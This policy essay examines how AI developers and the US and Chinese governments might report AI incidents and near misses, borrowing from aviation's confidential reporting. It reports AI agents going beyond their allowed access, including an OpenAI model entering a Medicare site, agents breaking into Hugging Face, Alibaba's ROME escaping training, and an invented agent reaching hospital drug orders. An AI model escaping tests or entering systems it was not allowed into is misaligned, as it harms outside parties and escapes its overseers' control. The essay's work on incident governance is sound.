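Two incidents at OpenAI suggest how long notice can take when a company decides for itself whom to tell. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the international press was covering it by 27 September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

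At least two months passed between the breach and the notice. How badly OpenAI performed depends on when it detected the breach, which EconoTimes does not report. The European and Californian deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI knew in June, it left an Australian government uninformed for months. If it found the breach in September while searching old records, it might have met even SAFE's deadline of four business days, and the failure would be in its monitoring.

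Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 required OpenAI to tell Australia, because each law directs reports to its own authorities. The breach also seems to fall outside both laws' definitions, since it injured nobody and did no serious damage. Under SAFE, the breach would have been reportable as unauthorized access to someone else's system, and OpenAI would have had to tell the Australians as soon as possible.

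The second case became public much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By 4 August, the SAFE draft named Hugging Face as a contributor. That same month METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. Outsiders could read this independent account before the Australian government had heard about the earlier incident.

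The legal position is less clear for Hugging Face than for Medicare. OpenAI has signed the European code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But the agents were taking part in an evaluation, so OpenAI could invoke the AI Act's exemption for testing. The Commission could answer that a break-in at a real company is no longer a test. Under California's SB 53, the break-in would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes or caused harm on the scale it requires.

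On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A state may have good reason to sue over an attack on another company, but the next developer to discover that its agents have broken into someone else's network will know about the lawsuit when it decides how much to disclose.

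## Which aviation safeguards could work for AI between rival states?

A developer that reports a break-in by its own AI agents may face a lawsuit at home. If its government passes the report to a rival state, the rival may block the developer's products, copy its methods or attack through the weakness the report describes. Aviation's protections mostly developed inside countries, where a legislature or regulator could limit how a report was shared or used, but nobody has that power over both the United States and China.

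### The case for copying aviation

In a 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Shrishak argued that AI developers need incentives to share near misses, and that aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting could be a guide. Catalogues of AI incidents rely on the press, which mostly covers events that caused harm. Near misses are also much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event, though nobody knows the ratio for AI.

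In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes flying into controlled airspace because another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". He reported the incident to NASA because it could not punish him and had no commercial stake. He thinks AI developers need a similar place to report. But he objects that SAFE, the exchange that technology companies proposed in August 2026, has no public body in NASA's role.

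Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer so easily. The US railway regulator copied it, and NASA again ran the system, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers guard technical details from one another, have almost no unions to negotiate protection for staff, and sell products that can cause harm in any industry. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that AI lacks aviation's specialist investigators. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), AI also changes quickly, and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

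Some of these objections have good answers. Governments could train investigators, and a system for the few companies that build the most advanced models would not have to cover every industry at first. Rapid change is itself a reason to collect reports of near misses, because last year's tests may not cover what a new model can do. The railway example is harder to answer because it suggests that a trusted recipient is not enough when companies see little benefit in joining. Governments might have to require them to take part.

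None of these answers deals with rival governments. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, treats aviation as the best guide to building a reporting system, but draws on arms control for cases where states must verify each other's compliance with limits.

### When is it worth reporting?

A pilot or a government has reason to report when

**B > p × L**

where *B* is the expected benefit of reporting, *p* is the chance that somebody uses the report against the reporter, and *L* is the loss if they do. The numbers below are invented. The pilot's are in days of pay and the government's in millions of dollars.

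| Situation | B | p | L | p × L | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot reports to the regulator, with no protection | 1 | 20% | 30 | 6 | No |
| Pilot reports to NASA | 1 | 1% | 30 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Pilot reports to NASA and can use the waiver | 4 | 1% | 30 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Government sends its rival a full report | 10 | 50% | 100 | 50 | No |
| Government sends only what the rival needs to fix the problem | 10 | 50% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
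| Government reports an intrusion the rival has already noticed | 60 | 50% | 20 | 10 | Yes |

The ban on using ASRS reports cuts the pilot's *p* from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that radar will reveal the violation anyway, and the pilot would then be suspended for 30 days, the expected loss is three days' pay. The waiver lets the pilot avoid that loss by reporting, so *B* rises from 1 to 4.

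The American government could give an AI developer a similar waiver, which would make the developer more willing to report to Washington. But the $50 million in the fourth row comes from what Beijing might do, and no American authority can waive that. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives an example of how safety information can affect trade. China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Nobody in Washington had supplied that information, but an American official drafting a notice to Beijing would have reason to worry about a similar reaction.

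The last two rows show when a government might report anyway. It can leave out the most damaging details, which reduces *L*. Or the rival may already have noticed the intrusion, in which case silence could look like guilt and the government reveals less by reporting. The Soviet Union and Iran admitted their shootdowns in similar circumstances.

Repeated dealings may also lower *p*, because a government that misuses one report may not receive another. This works only while the government has more to gain from future reports than from misusing the secret it already has.

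### Six safeguards

| Safeguard | What it relies on in aviation | Do the United States and China meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | A recipient that cannot punish and that reporters believe | Not jointly, though each could set up its own |
| Sanction waiver | An authority that controls the penalty | Only for each country's own penalties |
| De-identification | Many possible sources | No |
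| Limits on use | A rule that somebody can enforce | No, except by ending cooperation |
| Common format | Agreed definitions | Not yet, but they could |
| Public store of lessons | A publisher that can separate a lesson from a secret | Yes, for some lessons |

**Trusted intermediary.** NASA and the FAA belong to the same government, and Congress can settle disputes between them, but the United States and China have no common authority. An international body can help, but ICAO received the Flight 007 tapes only after the Soviet Union had fallen. Accascina suggests roles in SAFE for UN bodies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but China is not an OECD member. China has launched its own international AI organization in Shanghai. According to Xiao, some in Washington see it as a competitor to American initiatives.

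Each country could instead have its own intermediary, which would take confidential reports from developers and pass selected facts to its government. Wei and Heim give another reason not to assign this job to regulators, who may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad.

**Sanction waiver.** A domestic waiver would still help, because a government cannot pass on a report that it never receives. But Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, thought that after weeks of news about escaped agents, lawmakers and voters would be reluctant to give AI companies the limited immunity that pilots have. A US federal agency's promise to waive sanctions also would not by itself stop a state such as California from suing.

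**De-identification.** Suppose 20,000 pilots could have written a report. It contains three details, such as the aircraft type, the region and the time of day, and each fits one pilot in ten. If the details are independent, 20 pilots fit all three (20,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

If a report could have come from any of five AI developers, a reader who knows nothing else has a one-in-five chance of guessing which. If the report contains a detail that has a one-in-ten chance of fitting any given developer, the chance that it fits none of the other four is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. With three such independent details, the chance that none of the other four fits all three is 99.6 per cent. Finlayson and Ims worried that sources could be identified even among 75 nuclear power plants, a much larger group.

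Combining reports would help hide who made them. A yearly summary could list 14 cases of test agents using passwords that worked outside the test, without revealing which developers had found them. But a yearly summary is no use as a warning. And in a channel between two countries, the recipient always knows which country sent the message, so de-identification can at best protect the company.

**Limits on use.** The FAA obeys the ban on using ASRS reports because it is a federal regulation that a pilot can invoke. A promise between rivals has no such backing, so its value depends on whether the sender could detect a breach. If China published an American notice or cited it when banning a product, the United States would know and could stop sending details. If Chinese engineers studied the notice for weaknesses, the United States might never find out. The two governments could make useful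 promises about publication and punishment, but the sender should assume that the other side's engineers and intelligence services will read everything.

A **common format** for incident reports needs the least trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges shared protocols, including standards for reporting AI incidents, among the safer subjects for cooperation because they mostly set down what both sides already know. It also warns that governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

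The definitions of AI incidents and political terms need work. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that official definitions of an AI incident tend to require actual harm, while several public databases include near misses. They also ask whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the July attack on Hugging Face involved a swarm of 700 agents. A statistician could reasonably record that attack as one incident or as 700. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that when the two governments speak of "secure and controllable" AI, one may mean protecting users and the other protecting its own technology from foreigners.

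Either country can publish lessons in a **public store** without the other's agreement, and the other can read them, just as pilots anywhere can search the ASRS database. Accascina argues that reports should stay confidential and lessons should be public, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company can review. AI needs more exceptions than aviation because, as Wei and Heim point out, publishing a security weakness can help attackers. For example, it is safe to publish the advice "Give test agents passwords that expire", but not a working method of escape.

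### What a near miss gives away

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. Their paper is about joint research, but an incident report can carry the same risks.

Suppose a developer reports that an agent escaped from a test by finding an unknown flaw in widely used software, and that nobody noticed for nine hours. A rival learns from this that the model can find such flaws. It also learns of two weaknesses that somebody could exploit, which are that the software has a flaw and that the developer's monitoring is slow. By contrast, a pilot who reports a worn taxiway marking reveals almost nothing that would help a foreign air force or aircraft manufacturer.

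Remedies may be safer for rival states to share than accounts of the incidents behind them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An AI developer could similarly describe a better way to isolate agents during testing without disclosing the escape that prompted it. Sharing some other remedies would also help a rival build more capable models. Training models on human feedback, for example, has made them both safer and more capable.

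### What outsiders can see

Flores's second objection to the comparison with aviation was that controllers and military radar operators can watch an aircraft without waiting for a report, whereas the public learned of recent AI escapes only when the companies chose to disclose them. He wrote that Hugging Face contained the attack by OpenAI's agents on 16 July and that OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. His other example was ROME, an agent that escaped during training at Alibaba. A firewall caught it, but the team mistook the alert for an ordinary security incident until they matched the firewall's timestamps with their training records.

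Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists. It would, but the record would contain only what companies chose to report.

Flores's own examples show that outsiders can detect some AI incidents. In both cases, a security system or a victim detected a problem but could not identify the cause. Outsiders may still have less evidence than after a plane crash, which leaves wreckage and a missing aircraft. If an agent never leaves its developer's computers, nobody else sees anything. If it breaks into a foreign network, the victim may find the intrusion but be unable to tell whether it was a failed test or espionage.

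Developers can miss incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. So a government may first hear about a failure at one of its own companies from the foreign victim.

These differences affect which incidents rivals are likely to report. A government has little to gain by disclosing an escape that stayed inside an American or Chinese laboratory. It has a much stronger reason to explain an intrusion that the other side has found or will soon find. This is because, as Xiao warns, a distrustful government may have little time to decide whether a technical failure was an attack.

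### Proposals for a channel

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel but left its terms open. Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, had already suggested some in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They propose a voluntary channel for technical facts, which would not handle intelligence, disputes over who was responsible, or clearly hostile acts by either state. Civilian agencies would run it and exchange routine messages to keep it in working order. In one option, the US State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates leading American models by agreement with their developers, and the Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

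This plan requires no concessions from either side, but it would not cover most near misses. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response", so an agent reading a few hospital files would not qualify. The Cyberspace Administration is also China's main AI regulator, so a Chinese developer would be reporting its own mistakes to an agency that can punish it, as American pilots were in 1975. Although the channel would avoid questions of responsibility, the recipient of an alert will immediately want to know whether the intrusion was deliberate.

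A second IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suits near misses better. Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries signed in 1998. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information on risks, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. They could discuss a near miss at the next meeting, without pressure to respond within hours.

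Both states would have to send technical experts to any talks. At the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because of this mismatch.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* recommends that a government report an incident if an AI system causes death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour. The government would have 48 hours from the incident to send a short summary covering the model, the failure, whether anyone had contained it, its effects and the next steps. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

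These thresholds are clear, but they depend on harm or disruption, so a near miss that caused neither would not count. The $200,000 threshold is also low enough to include many ordinary software failures. A developer that discovers an intrusion after three days would already have missed the reporting deadline. A joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports, so each company's competitors would see its failures.

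*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to include near misses. Its criteria would require immediate international action, even without confirmed harm, if a model helped somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody stole its weights, or if its developer lost control of it. A near miss would prompt a less urgent alert if it revealed a failure likely to affect other systems or countries. The researchers tried these criteria on ten incidents, and the near-miss rule applied to an AI agent platform that had exposed its database but caused little harm.

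Triggers like these would suit rivals because a developer can often see that its model has escaped, but may not see any resulting harm if it happens abroad. The criteria are imperfect, though, and excluded an alleged ricin plot that Gomez and colleagues themselves described as a near miss.

People who have negotiated with China tend to expect little from an AI dialogue. Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate twelve possible topics for one. They gave a better than even chance of progress to only two, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety work were more optimistic. The samples are tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had seen agreed channels go unused.

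### The unanswered calls

The American and Chinese presidents got a secure telephone line in 1998. The following year, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, an American reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, and China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) recounts both episodes. The scholar Michael Green told The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang after the collision and failed. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the hotline went unanswered in both crises.

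A defence telephone link followed in 2008, but it is slow. One side asks for a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune (2023). In February 2023 China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The link did work in autumn 2020, when China feared an American attack and General Mark Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming.

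Freeman and McFarland think China answers hotline calls when it wants reassurance. At other times, its leaders suspect that hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near China. Chinese officials also cannot speak for the government until the leadership agrees on a response, which may take days.

The Belgrade call is the closest precedent for an AI notice, because the Americans had made a mistake and wanted to talk to the country they had harmed. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese power station, China might again not answer the phone. Moving the channel to civilian agencies, as Elmgren and Koh suggest, would avoid some of the suspensions that regularly interrupt military contacts. But calls to a president and a foreign ministry were also among those that failed in 1999 and 2001, so a civilian channel could fail too.

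Written messages might work better. Freeman and McFarland endorse the researcher Christian Ruhl's idea for a text channel that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could acknowledge a warning without committing the government to anything, and a warning can be useful even if nobody answers it. The North Pacific agreement of 1985 was similarly modest.

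Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an AI alert system would not need strategic trust as long as both countries acknowledged that they were vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the two governments could easily set one up, but questioned whether they would use it effectively. Exchanging routine messages about minor incidents would show early on whether they did, when a missed reply would do little damage.

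### One near miss, from start to finish

In the earlier invented example, an American agent escaped from a test and entered the records system of a hospital in Chengdu. Suppose it also gained permission to change patients' drug orders, but its developer stopped it before it changed any. A minimal system might handle this near miss as follows.

1. Within 24 hours of discovering the escape, the developer reports it to an American intermediary that has no power to punish. The government has promised not to use such reports against developers.
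2. The intermediary questions the developer's engineers, checks their records and drafts a notice.
3. The State Department sends the notice as text to a contact point in Beijing, where the duty officer acknowledges it.
4. The Chinese side warns the hospital and can send questions back.

The notice might read:

> Between 02:10 and 03:40 UTC on 13 May, an AI agent under test by a US company entered the records system of the hospital named below. It used the supplier's maintenance account, whose password was in a public file. It could have changed drug orders, but the company's records show that it changed none. The company stopped the agent at 03:40. No government agency directed it. Please close the account and check all drug orders from that period. We will send an update within 72 hours.

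The Americans withhold the names of the developer and the model, the agent's instructions, the purpose of the test, and how the agent got out. The hospital needs none of these to protect its patients. It needs to know which account to close, and in this case sharing that reveals little, since finding a password in a public file takes no great skill. If the agent had used an unknown software flaw, describing it would reveal something to China about the model's abilities, but withholding it would leave the hospital exposed. In that case, the intermediary could tell the software's maker, which could send a fix to every customer.

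China may use the notice to secure the hospital, check on patients and warn other hospitals that use the same supplier, but it agrees not to publish the notice or use it to punish the developer. It may still act on evidence from the hospital's own computers, as the FAA may act on radar data when it cannot use a pilot's report.

China can't verify that no government agency directed the agent, but the hospital can compare the times and account name in the notice with its own logs. If they match, the rest of the notice becomes somewhat more believable, and if they don't, China has good reason to distrust the next notice.

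Some months later, the intermediary could publish the lesson that developers everywhere should confirm, before a test begins, that the agent cannot reach the open internet. The intermediary would not need to mention China, the hospital or the company.
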